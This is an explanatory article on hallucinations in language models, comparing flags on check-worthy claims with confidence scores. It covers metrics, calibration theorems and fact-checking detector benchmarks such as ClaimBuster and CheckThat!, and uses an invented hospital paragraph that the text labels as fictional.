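# Flagging check-worthy claims in AI-written text, compared with relying on the model's own confidence

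## Two ways to warn a reader about a possible error

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes present false or invented statements as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Nobody has found a way to eliminate them, so developers have looked for ways to show readers where to take care. One way is to flag certain kinds of statements, such as citations, statistics and claims about causes. A flag means that a statement is worth checking and doesn't indicate whether it is true. The other way is to display a confidence score, which estimates how likely the model is to be right.

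Here is the kind of paragraph a model might write about hospital care. Everything in it is made up, including the people, the trial and the journal.

> Many hospitals now text patients daily after discharge to remind them to take their tablets. Okafor and Lindqvist (2019), in the *Journal of Discharge Medicine*, found that such messages cut missed doses by 34 percent. Maria Hendry, a pharmacist at one of the hospitals in the trial, wrote the messages. Patients missed fewer doses because the texts arrived at the same hour each day and built a habit. These reminders are the most humane use medicine has found for the mobile phone.

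Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, built three confidence displays for a study of medical questions: one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, and a heat map that shades less probable words a darker red. The table shows a heat map with made-up scores beside a check-worthiness flagger's marks.

| Part of the paragraph | Flag | Heat map |
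|---|---|---|
| Many hospitals send a daily message | None: too vague to look up | Pale |
| Okafor and Lindqvist (2019), with the journal | Check | Pale, 6% uncertain |
| 34 percent | Check | Pale, 8% uncertain |
| Maria Hendry wrote the messages | None: little depends on it | Red, 40% on the surname |
| The regular hour built a habit | Check | Pale, 10% uncertain |
| The most humane use | None: an opinion | Dark red, 65% on "humane" |

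The darkest word on the heat map is an adjective that nobody can check, and it had a low probability because many other adjectives would have fitted there. If the trial really reported a fall of 14 percent, the flag would lead a reader to the mistake and the heat map would not. If the error were in the pharmacist's name, the heat map would lead the reader to it and the flag would not. If the citation is sound, a reader who follows its flag will spend time on a search that turns up nothing wrong.

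### Claims, and which of them deserve a check

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation, even a true fact could count if the article did not contain it. The word later came to cover any fluent text that is factually wrong. The paper's own definition requires the evaluator to name a reference first, such as a document, a database or the real world. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference, and a claim that the reference cannot settle counts as unknown. The choice of reference can reverse the verdict. If a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a model's reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address is false according to the passage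 but true in the real world. For a reader who plans to act on an answer, the reference is usually the real world.

A sentence can make several claims, some true and others false. *FActScore* (2023), a method for scoring long answers, therefore evaluates atomic facts, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes as short statements that each contain a single piece of information. The second sentence of the hospital paragraph makes at least five such statements: that Okafor and Lindqvist studied the messages, that their article came out in 2019, that it appeared in that journal, that missed doses fell, and that they fell by 34 percent.

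Researchers have no settled rule for splitting a text into claims. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. If an average biography contained one false claim, its error rate would be about 5 percent under the first method and 3 percent under the second, even though the text was the same.

A verifiable claim is one that evidence could in principle show to be true or false. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) also requires the statement to be specific enough to guide a fact-checker to the evidence. The claim that MIT is among the best universities in a named ranking meets this test much more easily than "MIT is a good university", which barely passes. A statement of opinion can also contain a verifiable claim, and *AFaCTA* includes such statements, as with the medical claim in "I believe hydroxychloroquine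 cures COVID". The instructions in *TriQua* (2026), a method for evaluating factuality, have a rule for such "buried facts". If a text praises an innovative company for releasing a product, the release is still a claim to verify.

A check-worthy claim is a verifiable claim that is worth checking because it matters or could do harm if false. *MultiCW* (2026), a dataset of labelled claims, judges check-worthiness by public significance, controversy, influence on decisions and the standing of the source, and acknowledges that it is a matter of degree. *FActScore* instead gives every atomic fact equal weight.

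Ni and colleagues call verifiability and check-worthiness perpendicular, and they give examples of claims that have only one of the two properties. Annotators for one dataset labelled a tweet about Italy's national lockdown as not check-worthy, though anyone could verify it. Evidence can't settle whether Donald Trump likes well-done steak with ketchup, because that is a private preference, but by some definitions the claim is check-worthy because critics made it political. Majer and Šnajder (2024), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, require both properties before a claim warrants fact-checking, which excludes the claim about steak.

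Whether a claim is worth checking also depends on the reader. The 34 percent matters a lot to a hospital manager with a budget to spend and hardly at all to a novelist who wants a plausible detail. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, a collaboration with the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) left importance out of their labels for a similar reason. They thought that fact-checkers should judge importance and that this judgement changes with the news.

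A program that looks for citations, figures and names applies a third, narrower test. It takes little compute and catches much of what a reader would want to check in a model's answer, but it also flags sentences that don't need checking and misses some that do. Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) point out in *ContextClaim* that "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now" contains two names, but they belong to cartoon characters, so there is no real-world claim to verify. The program would miss the habit sentence in the hospital paragraph because it contains no name, number or citation, yet a hospital might redesign its service based on that sentence. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues gave claims of correlation or causation their own category.

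### Where check-worthiness came from

Flagging check-worthy claims began as a way to help journalists. In *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates*, Hassan, Li and Tremayne (2015) wanted software that would pick out the sentences a fact-checker should look at first, while the candidates were still speaking. They asked journalists, professors and students to sort sentences from American presidential debates into three classes: opinions and questions; facts of no public interest, such as "Next Tuesday is Election Day"; and factual claims whose truth the public would want to know, such as the claim that over a million and a quarter Americans were HIV-positive. By October 2015, a system built on this work, ClaimBuster, was posting claims from a televised debate as it went on, according to the journalism site First Draft.

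Numbers were the most useful single clue. They appeared in 45 percent of the check-worthy sentences and 6 percent of the non-factual ones. A program that looked only for numbers would still have missed more than half of the sentences the labellers thought worth checking.

Nobody in this exercise labelled a sentence true or false. The software used only the words, without knowing what the candidate knew or how sure the candidate felt. This kind of flagger can therefore be used on text by any author, including a language model whose internals it cannot access.

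### Four sources of a confidence signal

A confidence display needs a number. *Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts the methods for getting this number into four groups: asking the model how confident it is, reading its output probabilities, comparing repeated answers, and examining its internal states.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) begins "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100" and tells the model to output nothing else. Of the four signals, only this one should be called self-reported confidence. The model generates this number as text, in much the same way as it generates the answer being rated.

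As a model writes, it gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Villavicencio and colleagues used these generation probabilities to score the uncertainty of each word. They averaged the logarithms of the probabilities of the word's tokens, converted the average back into a probability and subtracted it from 1. If "Hendry" consisted of two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, the average would convert back to 0.6 and the word's uncertainty would be 40 percent.

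A low probability can mean several things. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) separate doubt about which claim to make next, doubt about how to word it, and doubt about the fact itself, which is the only kind that bears on truth. In their example, a short biography of Madonna, highlighting based on plain probability marked a correct claim and missed a wrong number of awards. Their method aims to remove the irrelevant doubt by comparing the chosen word only with alternatives that would make the same type of claim.

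Agreement between repeated answers avoids the problem of wording by another route. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put the same question to a model several times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Semantic entropy then measures the spread over the groups:

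H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0; an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. For longer texts the method first extracts the factual claims, writes questions to which each claim could be the answer, and puts those questions to the model again. It catches answers that are wrong and arbitrary, the kind that change from one run to the next. It does not help if the model has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time. Ten replies of "34 percent" would score as perfect agreement, whatever the trial had reported.

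The fourth signal comes from a classifier, often called a probe, that uses the numbers inside the model as it writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. The simplest version multiplies each internal number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the current token belongs to an invented item. An item's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Training a probe requires examples labelled as true or invented, so people or other programs must check those examples first.

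The choice of method often depends on how much access the user has to the model. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that stated confidence and repeated answers need only the model's text, though repetition multiplies the computation by the number of answers. Methods based on generation probabilities work only if the provider reveals those probabilities. Probes require the model's internal states, which many users of commercial models never see.

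### Measuring a warning

Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 20 of them false, and a tool marks 24 claims, 12 of them false. Precision, recall and specificity describe those marks, while calibration and AUC describe scores before anyone has chosen a cut-off for marking.

| Measure | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all claims with the property in question | 20 of 100 are false: 20% |
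| Precision | Share of marked claims that have the property | 12 of 24: 50% |
| Recall | Share of claims with the property that the tool marks | 12 of 20: 60% |
| Specificity | Share of claims without the property that the tool leaves alone | 68 of 80: 85% |
| Calibration | Match between confidence and the share of correct statements | Of 50 statements given 80%, 40 are right: a match |
| AUC | Chance that a random false claim gets a higher risk score than a random true one | False claims score 0.9 and 0.4, true ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1: 5 of 6 pairs in the right order, or 0.83 |

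An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Dividing precision by the base rate gives the lift, here 2.5.

Good calibration does not make a score useful for finding errors. In an extreme case given by Lin and colleagues, a model is right 80 percent of the time and attaches "80 percent" to every statement. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give a reader no reason to check one statement before another, and its AUC is 0.5. Conversely, a model that gives every true statement 99 percent and every false one 95 percent has an AUC of 1, although the false ones look almost certain.

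The property the tool is meant to find also matters. Obeso and colleagues tested how well the system that labelled their training data found false claims, by planting errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It caught 729 of 904 errors, a recall of 80.6 percent, and wrongly marked 15.8 percent of the unaltered items (a specificity of 84.2 percent). Hassan and colleagues reported 85 percent precision and 65 percent recall for finding check-worthy claims, so their figures don't measure how many marked sentences were untrue. Their detailed results also show that no single classifier reached both figures. The one with 85 percent precision had 47 percent recall, and the one with 65 percent recall had 69 percent precision. Higher precision usually comes with lower recall.

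### Who receives the flag

A flag can go to a reader, who then decides whether to look something up, or to an automatic checker. Li and colleagues describe claim detection as a filter, so that the later steps of finding evidence and judging the claim against it don't have to run on every sentence. A flag can also trigger a rule that holds back publication until somebody has cleared the claim. Confidence signals have similar uses. Farquhar and colleagues suggest warning the user, running a search or declining to answer, and Obeso and colleagues demonstrated a system that stops answering when its probe detects a high risk.

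The harm from a needless flag depends on how the flag is used. A reader of the hospital paragraph wastes a few minutes checking a sound citation. An automatic checker uses extra computing time, and it may also be unable to verify the habit claim, which no single document is likely to settle. A publication rule would hold back all three flagged passages, true or false, until a person or a program had checked them.

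## What each warning can catch in theory

The main argument for separate flags is that they still work when the model is confidently wrong. If a model invents a journal article and reports 99 percent confidence in it, a flagger marks the citation just as it would at 50 percent confidence, while the confidence score gives no warning.

Models do make confident errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues took trivia questions that open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters could reliably answer and changed the surrounding prompt, for example to a child's plea for help with a school project. The models then got some questions wrong, and 10 to 40 percent of those wrong answers scored above the certainty cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9 to 43 percent. Both ranges cover only errors on questions the model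 could otherwise answer, so they don't measure what share of all errors are confident.

Flags help a reader find errors only if false claims are more common among the flagged kinds of claim than elsewhere. If 10 percent of claims are false whether flagged or not, a reader who follows the flags will check claims that matter more but will find no more errors than by picking claims at random. A flag is also yes-or-no, so ten flagged citations all look equally urgent, whereas a confidence score ranks them. Only error counts can show whether errors are more common in citations, figures and names.

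### Lift and the checking budget

Lift is the error rate among flagged claims (precision) divided by the error rate among all claims (the base rate). It also equals the share of errors that are flagged divided by the share of claims that are flagged. At a lift of 1, checking flagged claims finds errors as often as checking claims at random, and at a lift of 3 it finds them three times as often. A tool can flag at most 100% of the errors, so one that flags a quarter of the claims has a lift of at most 4, and one that flags half has a lift of at most 2.

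An error under a flag still does harm if nobody looks it up, or if the search fails. The number that flags remove is:

errors removed = errors present × share flagged × chance the reader checks × chance the check succeeds

"Share flagged" here means the share of errors that are flagged. The two chances should also be the chances for false claims. If readers tend to skip the most plausible-looking falsehoods, using their average checking rate will give too high an answer.

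In an invented example, an answer has 40 claims, 4 of them false, and a reader has time to check 10. The flagger marks 10 claims, 3 of them false. The confidence warning marks the 10 claims with the lowest confidence, 2 of them false. Three claims carry both marks, and one of those is false. The last column assumes that the reader acts on 60 percent of the marks and that 90 percent of the checks succeed.

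| Claims on the list | Number | Errors among them | Lift | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at random | 10 | 1 on average | 1 | 0.54 |
| Flagged | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1.62 |
| Least confident | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.08 |
| Either signal | 17 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.16 |
| Both signals | 3 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.54 |

Checking every claim marked by either signal would catch all four errors, but the list is 17 claims long. A reader who picks 10 of them at random will find 2.4 errors on average, compared with 3 from following the flags alone. Checking only the claims marked by both signals gives a short list, but it misses three of the four errors.

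The reader's behaviour matters as much as the choice of signal. For the flagged claims, the formula gives 4 × 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.62 errors removed, so more than half of the four errors remain even though the flags covered three-quarters of them. A reader who used all ten checks on the flags would remove 2.7. The 60 percent is only an illustration, and experiments with readers give better figures.

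Random checking is also less reliable than its average suggests. Ten random checks have a 30 percent chance of missing all four errors. If the answer grows to 80 claims and still contains four errors, that chance rises to 58 percent. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) also found, in simulated audits, that a fixed number of random checks reveals least when a long text contains only a few errors.

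If the flagger instead marks 38 of the 40 claims, including all 4 false ones, its lift is only 1.05. Ten checks spread over its flags find 1.05 errors on average, against 1 for random checking. If the reader acts on 60 percent of the flags, the formula gives 2.16 errors removed, more than the 1.62 from the selective flagger, but almost all of the increase comes from doing more checks. Acting on that many flags takes about 23 checks, over twice the time available, and 23 random checks would remove about 2.05 errors.

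### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often certain models produce false statements. The result covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to new numbers, but it can only guess at the lunch unless its training text mentioned it.

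In this theorem, a model is "calibrated" if, among the pieces of information it generates with probability z, the average frequency in real text is also z. The definition does not involve the model's stated confidence. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls this property "generative calibration", which helps distinguish it from the calibration of stated confidence.

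The argument uses the Good-Turing estimate of how much future text will state facts missing from the training text. This share is close to the share of training samples that contain a fact seen exactly once. If 20 of 100 sampled statements appear once, about 20 percent of further statements will be new. A model with generative calibration must therefore produce statements missing from its training text about 20 percent of the time. It has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, and possible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, so nearly all of that 20 percent will be false.

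With at least 99 percent probability over the training data, the simplest version of the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and there are far more ways to be wrong than right.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text has no errors, and that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other, though weaker versions of the theorem relax this last assumption. Kalai and Vempala expect messier conditions to generally make matters worse, but acknowledge that some features of real text, such as several facts in one document,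 could lower the minimum. *Innovation* (2026) extends the result, showing under weaker assumptions that a model that goes beyond its training facts at all must produce falsehoods at a comparable rate, however large the training set.

The theorem's bound applies to each type of fact separately, which bears directly on flags. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once. About half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches would then be false. They expect references to be different because an article usually appears in many bibliographies, indexes and CVs, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent one. They suggest that invented references may come from limited model capacity.

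The theorem only partly supports flagging by type. It predicts that errors concentrate in facts that the training text seldom repeats, but a flagger has no access to how often each fact appeared. It would flag Einstein's birthday and an obscure chemist's birthday alike because the claims have the same form, though a model is far more likely to get the chemist's wrong.

### Why training rewards guessing

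A model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theory to models that take prompts and can decline to answer. They compared writing with a simpler task, in which a program sorts statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. On a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, they proved that:

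error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

where δ is a weak measure of generative miscalibration. Nothing distinguishes the right birthday from the 364 wrong ones if the training text never gave it, so sorting fails and the model must make errors when it writes. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should be wrong about at least 20 percent of birthdays. This holds after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate text.

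Later stages of training could teach the model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, even though o4-mini gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

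Their remedy is to state the penalty for an error in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and an error loses 3, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. In general, a cut-off at probability t needs a penalty of t/(1 − t) points.

### What the theory implies for confidence

None of this proves that confidence fails as a safeguard. The bounds limit what a pretrained model writes but leave open whether some other signal could identify what it made up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. Kalai and Vempala also treat evidence that models can detect their own hallucinations as compatible with their theorem.

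Confidence may do well on the errors that the theorem predicts. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Any method that compares repeated answers would have raised a warning.

The bound allows a model with poor generative calibration to hallucinate less, but poor calibration does not by itself reduce hallucination. In simulations for *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), the kind of random noise used to protect private training data disturbed calibration and raised the hallucination rate. Giving some training examples extra weight lowered the rate, but only modestly and unevenly.

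Another theorem, from *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026), gives a more direct reason not to rely on confidence. It concerns a model with limited memory that must judge whether a statement belongs to a list of true but patternless facts. Under the standard scoring rule for probabilities, the best strategy is to give every fact the same high confidence, most falsehoods zero, and the remaining falsehoods the same confidence as the facts. With b bits of memory per fact, those remaining falsehoods are 1 in 2ᵇ of all falsehoods, which is 1 in 32 for 5 bits and 1 in 1,024 for 10. No confidence cut-off can remove them without also rejecting every fact.

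Guo and Li trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters and found, as predicted, that some false strings scored as high as true ones. The exact result assumes that facts have no pattern, that falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that the model uses its memory as well as possible. It also applies to statements a model is asked to judge, so it doesn't give the share of a chatbot's own claims that would be confidently false.

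A flag alone doesn't solve this problem, because a flagger marks true and false book numbers alike. The new information comes from the library catalogue the reader then checks. Guo and Li make a similar point about models that look up facts in outside sources instead of depending on their own memory.

Even an imperfect confidence score can be useful for choosing what to check. Checking takes time but keeps the correct answers, whereas withholding low-confidence answers can discard many of them. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model that was wrong 25 percent of the time and whose well-calibrated confidence had an AUC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5 percent by withholding the least confident answers meant discarding 52 percent of the correct ones. With an AUC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28 percent.

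### When combining the signals helps

Two signals together catch more errors than either alone if they miss different errors. In the example with 40 claims, flags miss 25 percent of the errors and low confidence misses 50 percent. If the misses are independent, 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent of errors will escape both signals, so together they will catch 3.5 of the 4 errors on average. In the example they caught all 4, because the one error without a flag had low confidence. If both low-confidence errors had also been flagged, low confidence would have added only true claims to the list.

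The two warnings may not be independent in practice, because they can miss the same errors. A popular misconception may appear in thousands of training documents, so a model will repeat it with high confidence. A simple flagger will also miss it if the sentence has no name, figure or citation. Combining the warnings is useful when a model repeats an invented citation every time, since the flagger marks the citation even though the model's answers agree.

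A confidence score can also mean different things for different types of claim. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) warns against ranking all items together by uncertainty when the signal is more reliable for some kinds of item than for others. For example, a score of 80 percent might mean one error in five for dates but one in two for causal claims. In that case, the flagger's label for the type of claim helps to interpret the score, and a tool should estimate the chance of error separately for each type before comparing claims across types.

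### Which claim to check first

The chance of error is only one part of the decision. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a false statement about how much weight a lift can carry. Checks also differ in cost. A reader with limited time can rank claims by this rule:

priority = chance of error × cost of the error ÷ cost of checking

The table applies it to the invented hospital paragraph. It treats the heat map's scores as chances of error, which is generous to the heat map, and measures both costs in minutes of work.

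| Claim | Chance of error | Cost if false | Cost of checking | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 percent fewer missed doses | 8% | 600 | 5 | 9.6 |
| The article exists | 6% | 200 | 2 | 6 |
| The regular hour built a habit | 10% | 900 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Maria Hendry wrote the messages | 40% | 10 | 5 | 0.8 |

A reader who went by the model's confidence alone would check the pharmacist's name first, but the rule ranks it last. A priority above 1 means the check should save more time than it takes, if it succeeds. If a search had only an even chance of settling the claim about habit, the claim's priority would drop to 0.75, and the reader should probably leave it unchecked, or else not rely on it.

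The same calculation applies to automatic checkers. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that verify citations, rule-based programs cost a fraction of a cent per entry and language models cost about a hundred times as much. Language models are worth the extra cost mainly where false citations are common or where a person reviews the results. *BudgetVerify* (2026) tested selective checking on financial questions with six models and found large gains from the first checks and smaller ones as checking became more expensive. Leaving easy or already correct answers unchanged often gave better results.

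The rule treats each check as separate, but some checks overlap. A reader who opens Okafor and Lindqvist's article to confirm the 34 percent also confirms that the article exists, so the two checks take little more work than one.

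## Detector tests on speeches, news and social media

A detector saves a reader time only if it flags the claims that are worth checking. Most tests use text that people wrote or spoke. Researchers ask annotators to label each sentence as check-worthy or not, run the detector on the same sentences and count how often its labels match the annotators'.

### How ClaimBuster got its labels

The best-known set of labels is ClaimBuster's. Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, started with the transcripts of all 33 US general-election presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. They removed everything the moderators and questioners said, along with sentences of fewer than five words, which left 23,533 sentences. Under ClaimBuster's original three classes, about 66 percent of these were non-factual, 10 percent factual but unimportant and 24 percent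 check-worthy.

The labelling took 26 months and involved 405 paid participants, 91 percent of them students. Each participant first practised on 40 sentences with expert explanations. The website then showed them one random sentence at a time, with a button that revealed the four sentences before it. Participants pressed the button about 14 percent of the time.

Arslan and colleagues checked participants' work with hidden test sentences, about one in every ten, drawn from 1,032 on which three experts had agreed. In effect, participants gained 0.2 points for a correct answer, lost 2.5 for confusing a check-worthy sentence with a non-factual one, and lost 0.7 for any other mistake. The researchers trusted only participants who had labelled at least 50 sentences and scored zero or higher. That left 101 people: 86 students, five professors, four journalists and six others. Labelling of a sentence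 stopped once at least two of them, and more than half of those who had labelled it, had chosen the same class.

The dataset has no standard agreement score. The trusted participants contradicted the experts on only 5 percent of the hidden tests, but this figure overstates agreement because the team chose these participants for doing well on those tests, and chose test sentences on which the experts agreed. The number of labels each sentence needed is more informative. Two were enough for 64 percent of the non-factual sentences and 52 percent of the check-worthy ones, but for only 35 percent of the unimportant facts. The most common mistake on the hidden tests was to call an unimportant fact check-worthy, so people found it easier to recognise a factual statement than to decide whether it mattered.

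### From debates to tweets

Another way to get labels is to copy the choices of professional fact-checkers. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019, first presented in 2017), Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues collected fact-checks by nine news and fact-checking organisations of four debates from the 2016 campaign. At least one organisation checked 880 of the 5,415 sentences. Of those 880, 492 were checked by only one organisation, and just one sentence was checked by all nine.

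CheckThat! is a yearly competition in which research teams build fact-checking tools and test them on the same data. Its first edition also based its labels on which claims fact-checkers had chosen to check, according to *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (2018). Fact-checkers usually comment on a repeated claim only once, so the organisers marked the other occurrences in the debates by hand. They also produced an Arabic version of the data.

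Later editions added tweets, many of them about COVID-19, and the 2022 and 2023 data covered six languages. Annotators of the 2022 tweets answered separate questions about whether a tweet contained a verifiable claim and whether it needed a professional fact-checker. The English task used political transcripts again in 2024.

The way of scoring detectors changed as well. Gencheva and colleagues had their detector rank the sentences and measured how many of the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 were check-worthy, which suits a newsroom with time for a fixed number of checks. Later tests mostly ask for a yes or no on every sentence and report accuracy or F1, which combines precision and recall:

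F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector with 90 percent precision and 50 percent recall has an F1 of 0.64, so a high score requires both.

The 2026 edition has no check-worthiness task, although Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, still put that step first in the fact-checking process and note that experts have repeatedly stressed its importance. The three tasks come later in the process:

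- **Source retrieval.** Given a social media post that mentions a scientific study without linking to it, a system must find the study. It earns 1 point for ranking the right study first, 1/2 for second, and so on down to fifth place. The posts are in English, German and French.
- **Numerical and temporal claims.** Each claim comes with evidence and 20 chains of reasoning by a language model. The system must rank the chains by how well they lead to the right verdict, then give a verdict itself. The claims are in English, Spanish and Arabic.
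- **Writing fact-check articles.** The system receives a claim, its verdict and the evidence, and writes an article in English with citations. The scoring covers agreement with an expert's article, whether the cited evidence supports the text, and how much of the evidence the article cites.

### How the detectors work

The early detectors used features that researchers chose by hand. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, by Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, describes a version of ClaimBuster that learned a boundary between check-worthy sentences and all others, then converted a new sentence's position relative to that boundary into a probability.

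Gencheva and colleagues rebuilt ClaimBuster's features, which include words, parts of speech, types of name and sentence length. They added many more, including verb tense (most check-worthy claims concern the past), the number of negations, whether the speaker named the opponent, and whether the audience laughed or applauded. When they ranked a debate's sentences using all the features, a fact-checking organisation had checked 60 percent of the top 50. The figure was 40 percent with ClaimBuster's own scores and 16 percent with a random ranking.

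Fine-tuned classifiers don't need a list of features. They are language models trained first on large amounts of ordinary text, then on labelled sentences to predict the label. In a test by Majer and Šnajder, fine-tuned BERT reached an F1 of 0.94 on ClaimBuster sentences, compared with 0.80 for an older kind of classifier based on word frequencies. *FactFinders at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned Llama2-7b won the English task at CheckThat! 2024 against 25 other entries. The model sometimes gave different labels to the same sentence, so the team ran it five times and took the majority answer.

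A language model can be prompted to detect claims without further training. Majer and Šnajder turned the instructions given to human annotators for five datasets into prompts at four levels of detail, from a bare question to full guidelines with examples. On ClaimBuster, GPT-4-turbo's F1 rose from 0.81 with the bare question to 0.93 with the full guidelines. On environmental claims from company reports and articles, a brief list of labels worked best (0.77), while the full guidelines lowered F1 to 0.60. Adding the four preceding sentences as context to the full ClaimBuster prompt lowered GPT-4-turbo's F1 from 0.93 to 0.87.

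The same study ranked sentences by the probability the model gave to the label "check-worthy". GPT-4-turbo's ten highest-ranked ClaimBuster sentences were all check-worthy, as were nine of its top ten COVID-19 tweets. This probability measures the model's confidence in the label, not how likely the claim is to be true. Majer and Šnajder warn that ClaimBuster's labels may have been in the GPT models' training data, since the dataset had been public for years.

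Large models are expensive to run on every sentence. Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, wanted a cheaper detector for a fact-checking start-up. Their method asks a small model for a check-worthiness score between 0 and 1, finds the k most similar sentences that people have already labelled, and corrects the score by the model's average error on them:

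corrected score = model's score + average of (human label − model's score) over the k similar sentences

Suppose the model gives a new sentence a score of 0.8. It scored three similar sentences 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, but people labelled only the last one check-worthy. The errors (label minus score) are −0.9, −0.7 and +0.2, which average −0.47. Adding this average to the new sentence's score lowers it to 0.33, so the sentence isn't flagged.

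The correction helped most where a model flagged far too many sentences. Gemma 3 4B marked 66 percent of the sentences from the 2016 debates as check-worthy, when the true share was 26 percent. With ten similar labelled sentences, its weighted F1, which averages the F1 of both classes according to their size, rose from 0.57 to 0.76. For the much smaller Gemma 3 270M it rose from 0.11 to 0.72, but averaging the human labels of the similar sentences, without any model, gave 0.70, so the model added very little. The correction also introduced or worsened some errors. For example, people had labelled "I have no loans from Russia" check-worthy, but its score fell from 0.30 to −0.33.

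### Looking up names before deciding

It isn't always possible to tell from a sentence alone whether its claim can be checked. ContextClaim, a method by Li and colleagues, therefore finds the names in a sentence, searches Wikipedia for them and selects the most relevant extracts. A language model summarizes these in about 150 words, and a classifier uses the sentence and the summary to decide whether the claim is verifiable.

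Looking up names mentioned in the text and adding summaries by GPT-4o improved accuracy in 13 of 20 comparisons. Mistral's accuracy rose 12 percentage points on COVID-19 tweets but fell more than 3 points on PoliClaim, a set of sentences from political speeches. The method found names to look up in 92 percent of the tweets but only 38 percent of the speech sentences. Human raters gave the summaries 2.9 out of 3 for relevance but 1.6 for usefulness in judging whether a claim was verifiable.

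In *RAVE*, Li and Zubiaga (2025) searched the web instead. They scored each search result as 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × credibility, with credibility based on the type of website, and gave GPT-4o the three highest-scoring results. The scoring added almost nothing to F1. On the tweets, F1 was 0.857, the same as with the search engine's own top three results. On the speeches, it was 0.695, compared with 0.693 for three results chosen at random.

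RAVE's main weakness on speeches was low recall. It found only 53 percent of the verifiable sentences. Li and Zubiaga, who count events and objects as well as names as entities, report that 30 percent of the verifiable speech sentences contained no entity, compared with 81 percent of the unverifiable ones. If those shares hold for the 816 test sentences, flagging every sentence with an entity would give an F1 of about 0.77, better than RAVE's, but would still miss 30 percent of the verifiable sentences.

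### Fine-tuning against prompting

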